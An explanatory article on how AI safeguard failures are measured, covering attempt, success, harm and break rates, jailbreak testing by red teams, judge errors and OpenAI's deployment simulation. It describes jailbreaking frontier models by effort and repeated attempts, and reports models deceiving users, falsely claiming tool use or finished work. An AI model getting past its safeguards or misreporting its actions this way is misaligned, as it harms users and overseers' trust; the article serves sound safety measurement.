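# Attempt rate, success rate and harm rate: three measures of how often AI safeguards fail

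## Three rates and how they combine

Attempt rate, success rate and harm rate measure how often the safeguards on an AI model fail and how often the failure matters. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help making a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network. Many also run classifiers, separate models that screen inputs or outputs and block those they judge dangerous. Some users try to get past these defences. A way of prompting that succeeds is called a jailbreak, and one that works on nearly any request is a universal jailbreak. Developers use red teams of people or programs to find weak points before attackers do.

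The statement "the safeguards failed 5 per cent of the time" is ambiguous, because the 5 per cent could be a share of all user requests, of deliberate attacks, or of the attacks that one team of experts made in one test. Confusing these can make the risk look thousands of times larger or smaller than it is.

### Definitions

A failure is an output or action that the model's safeguards exist to prevent. The attempt rate is the share of conversations in which someone tries to get past the safeguards. Counting users instead of conversations gives a different number. The success rate is the share of attempts in which the model fails; researchers who run tests publish it as the "attack success rate". The harm rate is the share of failures that give the user usable help in causing harm, beyond what they could get elsewhere. Uplift is the usual term for how much more a person can do with the model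 than with the other tools available to them. A model that recites facts found in any public library may have broken its developer's rules without providing uplift.

The three rates form a chain of conditional probabilities:

P(usable help) = P(attempt) × P(failure, given an attempt) × P(usable help, given an attempt and a failure)

The left-hand side is the chance that a random conversation contains an attack that ends in usable help. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use the same rule for the successive phases of a cyberattack. As they note, it is the chain rule of probability, so the steps need not be independent. But each probability must be conditional on all the steps before it.

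Because of that requirement, the chain excludes failures that occur when nobody is attacking the model, such as a dangerous answer to an innocent question. Those failures count toward the prevalence, which is the share of all conversations that contain a failure, with or without an attack. A harm rate measured on accidental failures may not hold for the failures attackers obtain.

Despite its name, the harm rate counts cases in which someone obtains usable help, not the damage that follows. That person still has to act on the help, carry out the plan and avoid getting caught, and the result may be anything from nothing to a catastrophe. Expected-harm models account for damage by adding an estimate of how much harm each success does.

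### A worked example

The numbers that follow are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Suppose users hold 100 million conversations a day with a chatbot, each conversation contains at most one attempt, and the model fails only when attacked.

| Stage | Rate | Denominator | Number per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1 in 10,000 | conversations | 10,000 |
| Failures | 5 per cent | attempts | 500 |
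| Usable help | 1 in 1,000 | failures | 0.5 |

Five hundred failures among 100 million conversations is a rate of 1 in 200,000. Half a usable result per day means one every two days, or about 180 a year, which is 1 in 200 million conversations.

A journalist could truthfully write that the chatbot's safeguards fail 5 per cent of the time. Most readers would probably take that as a share of all conversations and assume 5 million failures a day, which is 10,000 times the real number of 500. They also couldn't tell from the figure that nearly all of those 500 responses were useless to the people who obtained them.

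The company could also truthfully announce that only 1 conversation in 200,000 contains a failure. Reading that figure as an attacker's chance of success would be the same mistake in reverse, because each attempt has a 1 in 20 chance of working. If attempts were independent and equally likely to work, someone who made 20 would have about a 64 per cent chance of getting through at least once.

The harm rate and the success rate can also change when the safeguards don't. If the number of ordinary conversations doubles and attacks stay the same, the harm rate falls to about 1 in 400,000, though there are still 500 failures a day. If 10,000 curious users a day start pasting in old jailbreaks that no longer work, the success rate halves to 2.5 per cent, again with 500 failures a day. A trend in either rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of failures.

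The number of people making the attempts also matters. Ten thousand attempts a day might come from 10,000 people who each try once, or from 100 people who each try a hundred times and see the safeguards fail five times. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the number of attackers and the number of attempts per attacker per year separately. The rates can only be multiplied if they all describe the same people using the same system, which is doubtful when one figure comes from a red team and another from the general public.

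### What published success rates count

The example treated the success rate as a share of attempts, but published figures often use a different denominator. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name "attack success rate" is misleading, because the number is usually the share of attack goals that testers met. A goal is typically one harmful request, and testers may try it once or hundreds of times. If they count the goal as met when any try works, more tries produce a higher rate.

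They criticise a comparison in an earlier study, which reported success rates of 89 per cent for one method of attack and 31 per cent for a rival method on the same model. The first method drew 392 responses to each request and kept the most promising one, while the rival got a single response. If each response has only a 1 per cent chance of success, 392 responses will include at least one success 98 per cent of the time. The two percentages therefore measure different things and cannot show which method is better.

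If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show that a 1 per cent chance grows to about 60 per cent over 90 tries. They warn that real attackers adapt and that some requests are harder than others, so the formula is an illustration rather than a forecast. They also saw the effect in an experiment that put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open-weight model, without any jailbreak. Another language model judged whether each answer was willing, specific and convincing. The judge counted no successes with one response per request, but when they sent each request 100 times in the same wording, it counted at least one success for half of the requests.

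The break rate is the share of test scenarios in which at least one of many attempts succeeds. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives both the success rate and the break rate for the same tests, in which an automated attacker called Shade searched for ways past the safeguards. Individual attempts rarely worked in any area. With repeated attempts, Shade broke fewer than half of the biological and chemical scenarios, but most of the scenarios in areas such as hacking and influence operations. A reader who saw only the success rate would have called the model robust in all of these areas.

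The numerator varies just as much, depending on what counts as a success. Nguyen and colleagues tested one family of attacks on three models with 50 requests each, or 150 cases in all. A crude criterion that counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success gave 144 successes, or 96.0 per cent. When a language model graded the answers on whether they were willing, specific and convincing, 4 counted as successes, or 2.7 per cent. The researchers also read the 50 final responses selected from one of the models and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

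The line between a failure and a useful failure can therefore sit at different places in the chain. Suppose the invented chatbot's company adopted a laxer criterion and counted 1,000 failures a day instead of 500. The success rate would rise to 10 per cent, the harm rate would fall to 1 in 2,000, and attackers would still get one usable result every two days. But multiplying the success rate under the lax criterion by the harm rate under the strict one would double the apparent danger, and with a gap like the one between 96.0 and 2.7 per cent, the same mistake could inflate it far more.

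### Earlier versions of the distinction

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) proposes three stages for judging how likely people are to misuse an AI system in a given way: plausibility, performance and observed use. Researchers first ask whether the system can do the harmful thing even once, then how well it does it, and finally whether people use it that way in practice.

Observed use comes closest to the attempt rate. Goldstein and Sastry list its frequency among the things to establish, along with who the users are and what exactly they do. They note that one terrorist asking a model once about a chemical weapon is a very different risk from dozens of groups asking routinely. But the match is loose, because observed misuse includes successful attacks and misuse that needed no jailbreak, and it leaves out misuse that nobody noticed. If the unnoticed cases differ systematically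 from the rest, the sample is biased as well as incomplete.

Performance corresponds mostly to the harm rate, because it includes the comparison with other tools. Goldstein and Sastry give the example of a 2023 exercise in which students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) got chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. The exercise drew policymakers' attention, but it did not compare the chatbots with an ordinary search engine, so it could not show uplift. It demonstrated failures but left the harm rate unknown. Follow-up studies that did test for uplift had less clear results. Performance also covers reliability, cost and ease of use, so it is broader than the harm rate. Part of the success rate belongs here too, because a model whose safeguards fail in only one attack in twenty is an unreliable tool.

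Plausibility has no exact counterpart among the three rates. It is similar to the break rate in that a single success is enough to show that a behaviour is plausible. A lack of successes is much weaker evidence that it isn't, since a better prompt or another tool might still draw out the behaviour. Goldstein and Sastry conclude that policymakers should not rely on any one stage. Their stages are research questions in the order a developer can investigate them, with real-world use last. Goldstein and Sastry do not propose multiplying the answers.

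A forerunner from information security does involve multiplication. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)*, an industry consortium standard, defines risk as the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss. It calculates the frequency of loss by multiplying threat event frequency, which is how often someone acts against an asset per unit of time, by vulnerability, which is the probability that such an action causes a loss. For example, a hacker's failed attack on a web server is a threat event but not a loss event.

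Vulnerability is the same as the success rate, and the standard suggests estimating it as the fraction of threat events that become loss events. Threat event frequency is the attempt rate expressed as a count. The Open Group splits it into how often potential attackers come into contact with the asset and how likely they are to act once they do. If every user of the invented chatbot counts as a potential attacker, there are 100 million contacts a day, the probability of action is 1 in 10,000, and the threat event frequency is 10,000 a day.

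The standard also makes clear that an asset's vulnerability always depends on the kind of force and on who applies it. A rope's tensile strength, for example, matters when a weight hangs from it but not in a fire. Likewise, a success rate measured with one kind of attack and one group of attackers applies only to that kind of attack and that group.

The harm rate has no counterpart in The Open Group's model. The Open Group measures loss in money from the owner's side, and the owner of a customer database has already suffered a loss when a thief copies it. Jailbreaking a chatbot mostly endangers outsiders, and only if the answer is of some use, so there is an extra step between the breach and the damage. Loss magnitude is the size of a loss that has occurred, so it corresponds to the step after the harm rate rather than to the harm rate itself. The Open Group notes that most losses from information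 systems are small, with a remote chance of a very large one. If AI misuse has a similar pattern, the number of usable results will be a poor guide to total damage.

The 2012 *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) comes closer in one respect, because it includes harm to individuals, other organisations and the country. Assessors first judge how likely someone is to start an attack, then how likely an attack, once started, is to have an adverse impact, and combine the two. They judge the size of the impact separately. For a chatbot, the second judgement would cover both the success rate and the harm rate. With a success rate of 5 per cent and a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, 1 attempt in 20,000 would lead to harm.

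NIST's method for combining the two judgements contains an error. Assessors may grade each judgement in words and look up the result in a table. The FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* works through the case of an attack meant to knock a website offline. If an attack is moderately likely and very likely to succeed when it comes, the table gives a high likelihood of loss. Loss from attacks would then be more likely than the attacks themselves, which is impossible. A footnote in NIST's guide describes the grades as scores, not likelihoods in the strict sense, but *Fixing NIST 800-30* calls this unconvincing because the scales run from 0 to 100. The same check works on any claim about AI safeguards, because there can't be more failures under attack than attempts, or more usable results than failures.

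### Four views

Researchers and companies disagree about which of these numbers should guide safety decisions. Some judge a model by whether attacks succeed. One reason is that a universal jailbreak can be reused, as Xander Davies explains in *State of Jailbreaks*. Another is that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found one in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Others count failures in ordinary use. OpenAI, for example, has a new model write its own answers to recent real conversations, then uses them to estimate how often undesired behaviour will occur after release. A third group counts only failures that give an attacker real help, so it matters to them whether a jailbroken model still answers competently, which *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tests. Still others want to multiply everything into expected harm. *An Example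 Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes one way to combine the number of attempts, their chance of success for the time invested and the damage per success, and then subtract the risk that would exist without AI assistance.

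## The view that a model should be judged by whether attacks succeed

People who judge a model by whether attacks succeed reason the way computer security specialists do. The average failure rate in ordinary use is a fair guide to how often ordinary users will meet a failure, but not to how often attackers will, because attackers look for inputs that make the model fail. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in a billion. A company that sampled a million conversations would almost certainly find nothing wrong, but someone who knew the prompt could get the dangerous answer whenever they liked.

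Attackers can also reuse and share what they find. Discovering a universal jailbreak may take great skill and a lot of time, but others can then copy it without either. A low attempt rate is therefore little reassurance, because one successful attempt can give everyone else a working jailbreak.

OpenAI reasons similarly about hacking in its system card (a developer's safety report) for GPT-5.6, a family of models from mid-2026. It concentrates on universal jailbreaks and worries less about those that work on a single task. Serious help with hacking takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and OpenAI argues that the effort would grow exponentially for an attacker who needed a separate jailbreak for each one. This is true if a single refusal ruins the whole operation, because a method that works on 95 per cent of steps gets through 100 steps in a row only 0.6 per cent of the time.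 If the attacker can retry a refused step, the expected number of tries grows only in proportion to the number of steps. A universal jailbreak would save the attacker this extra work in both cases.

### How long it takes to break a model

The simplest test is whether anyone can break the model at all, but this no longer distinguishes between models because AISI has broken every one it has tested. Davies's team at AISI instead records how long each break takes, a measure Davies called "a pretty rough metric" in a December 2025 talk.

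One model took about ten minutes to break, and a model released six months later took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. Part of that gap arose because the team broke the earlier model with an attack that was already public, so they didn't have to invent one.

The time also depends on what the testers ask for. On one model, the team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Across recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. Davies thinks this explains why outsiders get contradictory impressions, because a company can truthfully report that its model is robust on the same day that people post its toxic outputs on social media.

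Davies credits the improvement mainly to deliberate spending on classifiers and extra training, and much less to models becoming more intelligent. In a contest that AISI ran with Gray Swan, a company that organises red-teaming competitions, more capable models tended to be slightly harder to break. But according to the summary of Davies's talk, scores on a capability benchmark accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness. According to the same summary, open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Attackers who control the weights can remove the safeguards altogether.

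In 2026, AISI was still reporting how many hours its attacks took. Its experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request they tested, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. A configuration problem then kept them from checking OpenAI's fix. With GPT-5.6, AISI and OpenAI went through several rounds of attack and repair. AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours, and told OpenAI to expect more like them.

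Safeguards may have improved even if the time needed to break them has held steady, because Davies says that AISI has answered each advance by defenders with more sophisticated attacks. AISI's testers also had help on GPT-5.6 that real attackers lack. They could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and they saw the classifiers' verdicts as they worked.

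In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI instead estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help from a model with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It tested four models under identical conditions. It broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000.

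This seems to contradict AISI's results on GPT-5.6, but the two organisations ran different tests. AISI had inside information about the safeguards, and OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks that AISI reported before the launch. "Held" also means only that FAR.AI's attacks failed. Time and price depend on the attacker as much as on the model, so somebody with a better method might pay less than $14,000, and a less skilled team might need far longer than AISI's six hours.

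### From one attempt to many

A success rate per attempt looks more precise than a number of hours, and anyone who wants to know whether a persistent attacker will get through can try to convert it into a break rate. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that one attempt gets a model to help with chemical weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, the chance is 5.7 per cent. If every attempt had that chance and all were independent, the probability of at least one success in 50 attempts would be

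1 − (1 − 0.057)^50 ≈ 0.95

The same calculation for two OpenAI models from that month shows how persistence narrows the differences.

| Model | One attempt (measured) | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 44% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 21% | 69% | 99% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 13% | 51% | 94% |

An attacker who gets one try is four times as likely to break Gemini 4 Neon as GPT-6.2 Astra. With 200 tries, the attacker would very probably break either. The lower rate still gives some protection, because reaching a 95 per cent chance of success takes about 210 attempts against GPT-6.2 Astra and about 50 against Gemini 4 Neon. But if each attempt costs a few cents and takes a few seconds, the extra attempts may not be much of an obstacle.

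Real attempts are not independent, though, and they don't all have the same chance of success, because some requests are much harder than others. Suppose the 5.7 per cent was an average over 100 scenarios, of which 57 had a 10 per cent chance of breaking at each attempt and 43 could not break at all. Fifty attempts at each scenario would then break about 57 of them, rather than the 95 the formula gives. Someone who had failed 50 times would almost certainly be facing an unbreakable scenario, so the next attempt would have almost no chance. By itself, uneven difficulty can only make the break rate lower than the formula's figure.

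Chouldechova and colleagues found that the spread of success across requests matters when they varied the randomness in the responses of two small Llama 2 models. They put 100 harmful requests to the models and collected 49 responses per request at each of 49 settings. The share of single responses that succeeded stayed at about 20 per cent, except at the most random settings, but the share of requests with at least one success (the break rate) rose as randomness increased. The extra randomness reduced the chance of success for many requests but gave a small chance to others that previously had almost none, and even a small chance per response makes at least one success in 49 much more likely. Two systems can therefore have the same success rate and quite different break rates.

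They also found that repeating a request without a jailbreak can work about as well as using one. An earlier study had compared 17 jailbreak methods, allowing around 50 tries per request, and reported an 88 per cent success rate for the best one on Llama 2 7B. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same model that study's requests 50 times each with no jailbreak, at a high randomness setting, and came within about five percentage points of that figure. They used a different judge, so the comparison is loose, but the best method's score may be due mostly to the number of tries.

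Attackers can learn from a refusal and change their approach, so a later attempt can have a better chance than the first. How much this helps is uncertain. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) had an AI attacker revise its own prompts against three Anthropic models. Most of the successes came within the first one or two rounds of revision. Further rounds added little, which suggests that the attacker soon ran out of easy requests.

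Defenders also respond to repeated attempts. OpenAI reviews accounts that repeatedly trigger its monitoring and can restrict or suspend them, so an attacker may not get 50 attempts from one account. Sharing methods links attempts even more strongly. Thousands of people can succeed with a public method until the developer blocks it, when it stops working for everyone at once. Their probabilities of success therefore can't be multiplied as if their attempts were independent.

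Successes were unevenly spread among participants in Gray Swan's own contest in November 2026. Over twelve days, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to the competing models, and 157,308 of the messages, or 2.8 per cent, produced a break. Only 1,179 people, about 26 per cent, broke any model, and they averaged 133 breaks each. If everyone had sent the average number of messages, more than 1,200, and each message had an independent 2.8 per cent chance of success, almost everyone would have broken a model.

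This may be partly because many people gave up early. Someone who sends ten messages, each with a 2.8 per cent chance of success, has a 75 per cent chance of never succeeding. Skill and the reuse of methods that worked probably matter too. Success rates also varied widely between models, from 0.3 per cent of attempts on the hardest to 11.4 per cent on the easiest. Gray Swan's totals don't show how much each of these causes contributed.

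Developers can avoid the conversion by measuring the break rate directly, as Reflection did for its Beam model. In the tests for the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the automated attacker Shade had up to 200 attempts at each scenario, including 50 biological and 50 chemical ones. An answer had to earn roughly 70 per cent of the points on a detailed marking scheme to count as a success. If each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of success, 200 attempts per scenario would have broken 87 per cent of the scenarios. Shade broke under half, so either the chance per attempt was much smaller or the successes clustered in a few scenarios.

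Reflection warns against taking the success rate as a measure of whether anyone can break the model, because Shade by design tries many approaches that fail. Searching a wider range of approaches would lower the success rate and might raise the break rate. For someone worried about determined attackers, the break rate is clearly the better measure. But it should be reported with the number of attempts allowed, since a break rate below half at 200 attempts might rise above half at 2,000. Beam's figures also cover only attacks made by typing prompts, while Reflection has released the weights, so anyone can download and alter the model.

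### When two success rates can be compared

Buyers, journalists and regulators often use success rates to rank models. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that most of these comparisons lack support, and they set out two conditions that together would make a comparison meaningful.

They treat a published success rate as an estimate of the probability that an attack of a certain kind succeeds. That probability depends on three choices: what counts as a success, which harmful requests the testers draw from, and what resources and access the attacker has. Their first condition for comparing two rates, conceptual coherence, is that it must make sense to compare the underlying probabilities. A medical researcher would not compare two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under an old one, however many patients took part. The second condition, measurement validity, is that each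 published rate must accurately estimate its own probability. If either condition fails, larger samples won't fix the comparison.

Nguyen and colleagues show that a difference in the number of responses each attack method is allowed can decide which one ranks higher. They tested two methods on the small model Vicuna-7B. The first succeeded 32 per cent of the time with one response per request, and the second 64 per cent with up to 25. When both were allowed at most five responses, the first scored 66 per cent and the second 16. The change also altered how the second method searched, so the number of responses doesn't account for the whole reversal.

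Franco's study is a good case for applying both conditions because it publishes enough detail. The AI attacker worked from 7,826 harmful requests. Five AI judges from different companies reviewed each answer that an automatic scorer had flagged, and Franco counted a success only when at least four of them found the answer harmful. The first rounds covered Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a later one covered Fable 5.1.

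| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed successes | 1,315 | 620 | 1,282 |
| Attempts | 66,954 | 66,374 | 15,652 |
| Success rate, all attacks | 2.0% | 0.9% | 8.2% |
| Success rate, two attack types used on all three | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |

Franco ran four types of attack against the older models and only two against Fable 5.1, so neither the raw counts nor the overall success rates compare the models fairly. Fable 5.1 looks about as robust as Opus 4.8 on the raw counts, but four times worse when they are divided by the number of attempts. Nearly 47,000 of the attempts against each older model used fixed templates that almost never worked, which lowers the older models' overall rates. Only the last row compares the same attacks on the same requests.

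Even that row uses "attempt" in two senses, a single message for one of the two attack types and a whole automated search for the other. Franco also used a newer AI attacker for the Fable 5.1 round, so the row compares pairs of attacker and model rather than the models alone. Franco therefore considers the direction of the gap between the two Fable models defensible but its size uncertain.

The models also differed in how often they answered. Opus 4.8 replied to 91 per cent of the attempts in the last row and Fable 5 to only 56 per cent. In the automated searches, the success rates were 8.5 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 5.0 per cent for Fable 5, but among attempts that drew an answer they were almost equal, at 10.1 and 9.7 per cent. Franco concludes that much of Fable 5's advantage in those searches came from declining to engage. That advantage should count in a measure of how often attackers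 get through, because an unanswered attempt is a failed attack, but a measure of how the model holds up once it starts answering should leave unanswered attempts out of the denominator.

### Who decides what counts as a success

The second condition, accurate measurement, can fail if the requests aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly forbidden requests. Models gave "successful" answers to these 31 to 52 per cent of the time without a jailbreak. One was for tips on using adult dating apps. Answering ten requests about political activity would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy in only one case, yet the earlier study had presented the high success rate in that category as a weakness of OpenAI's models.

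The judge is a further source of error. If *a* is the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of harmless answers that the judge wrongly counts, then the expected published rate is

*ta* + *f*(1 − *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that both fail in exactly half of attacks, and a judge that is right 80 per cent of the time about each. If the judge's mistakes are more often false alarms for one model and more often missed successes for the other, the published success rates would be 60 and 46 per cent, a gap caused entirely by the judge's errors.

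False alarms matter most for robust models. If attacks succeed 1 per cent of the time, and the judge catches every success but also wrongly counts 3 per cent of harmless answers as successes, the published rate will be about 4 per cent. About three in four of the counted successes will be mistakes. As true success rates fall, developers need better judges to keep the published rates meaningful.

Repeated attempts make this worse, because the judge also gets repeated chances to be wrong. A judge with a 1 per cent false alarm rate that reads 100 harmless answers has a 63 per cent chance of flagging at least one, if its errors are independent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes tests of its models against attackers with increasing budgets, without the full safeguards used in production, and reports how well the model resists attack in the worst case. OpenAI expects noisier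 results at high budgets because both the model and the grader then have to be reliable in every scenario.

Nguyen and colleagues put numbers on the judge's influence by scoring the answers from their repeated-request experiment on Llama 2-7B in four ways:

| Method of judging | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|
| Search for stock refusal phrases | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
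| AI judge that rates how specific and convincing answers are | 50% |
| Informal reading by a researcher | about 42% |

The search for refusal phrases counted even incoherent text as a success if it contained words from the request. The 42 per cent figure is not fully reliable either, because it rests on one person's subjective impression. The AI judge largely agreed with that person, which is some reason to trust the judge here, but Nguyen and colleagues had not validated it independently. The true share is probably near half, and the 100 per cent figure is an artefact of the phrase search.

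A ranking of models can stay the same even when a different judging rule changes their success rates. In Franco's comparison of the two attack types used on all three models, the success rates are 1.4 per cent for Opus 4.8, 0.8 per cent for Fable 5 and 4.1 per cent for Fable 5.1 when all five judges must agree. When one judge is enough, they rise to 10.4, 4.5 and 9.9 per cent. Fable 5 is the most robust under every rule. Opus 4.8 beats Fable 5.1 only when at least three judges must agree, and does slightly worse under the laxer rules. A buyer could rely on Fable 5's lead but should hesitate over the order of the other two.

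### The 83 per cent in the GPT-5.6 system card

OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time to search for universal jailbreaks through automated red-teaming. The GPT-5.6 system card reports that, with the best of these jailbreaks, the model completed 83.0 per cent of tasks on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tests that can involve hundreds of separate actions. A hurried reader could mistake this figure for AISI's success rate against the model.

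| Condition | CyberGym tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 83.6% |
| Best jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| Best jailbreak, safeguards on, first campaign | 10.0% |
| Best jailbreak, after further fixes | 0% |

The 83.0 per cent was measured with blocking switched off, so it shows only that the jailbreak hardly reduced the model's hacking ability. An attacker using the real product would also have had to get past the blocking. The 10.0 per cent is therefore the closest figure to a success rate under realistic conditions, and OpenAI had reduced it to zero for this particular attack before the launch.

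The 0 per cent figure is just as easy to misread, because it covers one jailbreak that OpenAI already knew about, and AISI kept finding others. OpenAI gives no percentage for AISI's tests and reports only that AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round. Readers would think the safeguards nearly useless if they picked the 83 per cent figure and unbreakable if they picked 0 per cent.

### Acting on a successful attack

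Chouldechova and colleagues exempt one use of red-teaming from their criticism. Testers who look for a single example of bad behaviour, to prove that it can happen, are not estimating a rate, so they don't have to satisfy the conditions for comparing rates. The security argument is strongest when it rests on a single example. AISI can demonstrate a universal jailbreak and let the developer reproduce it, and the worry that a jailbreak will be shared applies even if only one works.

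The argument is weaker when people use a success rate to make claims about harm in the world. Franco writes that with millions of interactions a day, success rates like those in the study mean a steady stream of harmful outputs. But the rates apply only to attacks, and Franco did not measure how many of the interactions are attacks. Franco also tested the models without the filters and monitoring used in production, and says that these would lower the real success rate.

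According to Forkast, a news site, the US government disabled Fable 5 in June 2026 because of jailbreaks and lifted the controls on 1 July after negotiations. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly, even though Forkast reads AISI's findings as suggesting that its jailbreaks may have been more severe than Fable 5's. A rule against releasing any model that somebody has jailbroken would not have usefully resolved this inconsistency, because it would have kept every model AISI has tested off the market. A regulator who wants to allow some models and stop others needs further criteria, such as how much effort a jailbreak takes or whether the model's answers would be of any use to an attacker.

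## The view that failures should be counted in ordinary use

Most people who use a chatbot never try to get past its safeguards, so an attacker's chance of success is a poor guide to the failures they will encounter. Many failures don't involve an attacker, such as when a model invents facts, claims to have finished work it hasn't done, or encourages a lonely user to depend on it. Unlike the success rate, prevalence includes these failures.

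Prevalence also shows how many failures a small rate produces in heavy use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in about 322 of every 100,000 replies, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 presented something as true although its own reasoning indicated otherwise. At that rate, a service that sent 100 million replies a day would send about 322,000 such replies daily. A red team testing whether the model helps with weapons would have no reason to count them.

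### Tests built from hard cases

OpenAI tests new models on its Production Benchmarks, a set of conversations based on real ones. It introduced them because recent models scored almost perfectly on an older set, which no longer showed whether one model was safer than the last. OpenAI built the new set around cases that existing models handled badly, so it is not a sample of ordinary use, despite its name. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns, "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic." It includes similar caveats for the tests of known jailbreaks and of safety for users under 18.

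Williams and colleagues, who developed their method at OpenAI, give both kinds of figure for GPT-5.4:

| Type of failure | Failure rate on the hard test | Failures per 100,000 replies in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

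On the hard test, the model failed more often on graphic violence than on sexual content, but in real use, failures with sexual content were eight times as common. The failure rate on the test is about 60 times the rate in real use for sexual content and more than 1,200 times for graphic violence, so no single correction factor would convert test rates into real ones. The last two rows show that a perfect test score doesn't guarantee an absence of failures in real use.

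If a share *h* of real requests are as hard as those in the test, the prevalence is

*h* × (failure rate on hard requests) + (1 − *h*) × (failure rate on all other requests)

The test measures only the first of the two failure rates. It leaves out *h*, which differs from topic to topic, and failures on easier requests. If every real failure came from a request as hard as the test's, the failures on graphic violence would require about 80 such requests in every 100,000 real ones, and the failures on sexual content about 1,600.

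The scores aren't very reliable even for comparing a new model with the last, although OpenAI presents them as a guide to relative performance. In 13 cases, the real rate of some type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one GPT-5 model and the next, and the hard test showed the correct direction of change in only 7. Three of the other six cases concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test could not show any change.

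### Deployment Simulation

Deployment Simulation, which OpenAI published in June 2026, is a way to estimate prevalence before a release. The researchers take a random sample of messages that users sent to the previous model, each with the conversation before it. They delete everything after the message and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed before.

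The researchers add whatever they find to their list and write grading instructions for each item, which they don't change afterwards. Another model grades the replies, and the share it marks as failures is the forecast. After the release, the researchers grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the failure rate with the forecast.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, estimates that 8.6 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol would break the company's harassment policy. This is a share of replies, whereas prevalence in the strict sense is a share of conversations. At a rate of 110 failures per 100,000 replies, up to 1.1 per cent of ten-reply conversations could contain a failure, or fewer if several failures tend to occur in the same conversation.

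Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They forecast 20 types of failure for GPT-5.4, including these five:

| Failures per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
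| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5 across several models. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for the hard test.

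The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The researchers predicted that this would become rarer, but it became three times as common, 21 times the rate they had forecast. Most of the largest errors arose because the simulated environment differed from the real product. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so better engineering could probably remove the worst errors.

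It takes much less work to forecast that the new model will fail as often as the old one. The simulation was more accurate than this forecast for 11 of the 20 types of failure, but it did no better on the average score that the researchers had chosen in advance. Among the 11 types whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate for 8. Nobody knows beforehand which rates will change that much, so the method is more useful for warning of large changes than for measuring small ones precisely.

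The GPT-5.4 test was also weaker than one with forecasts made entirely before release, because the researchers improved the simulation after the model came out. They did finalize the new forecasts before anyone on the team looked at the results. OpenAI later changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5.

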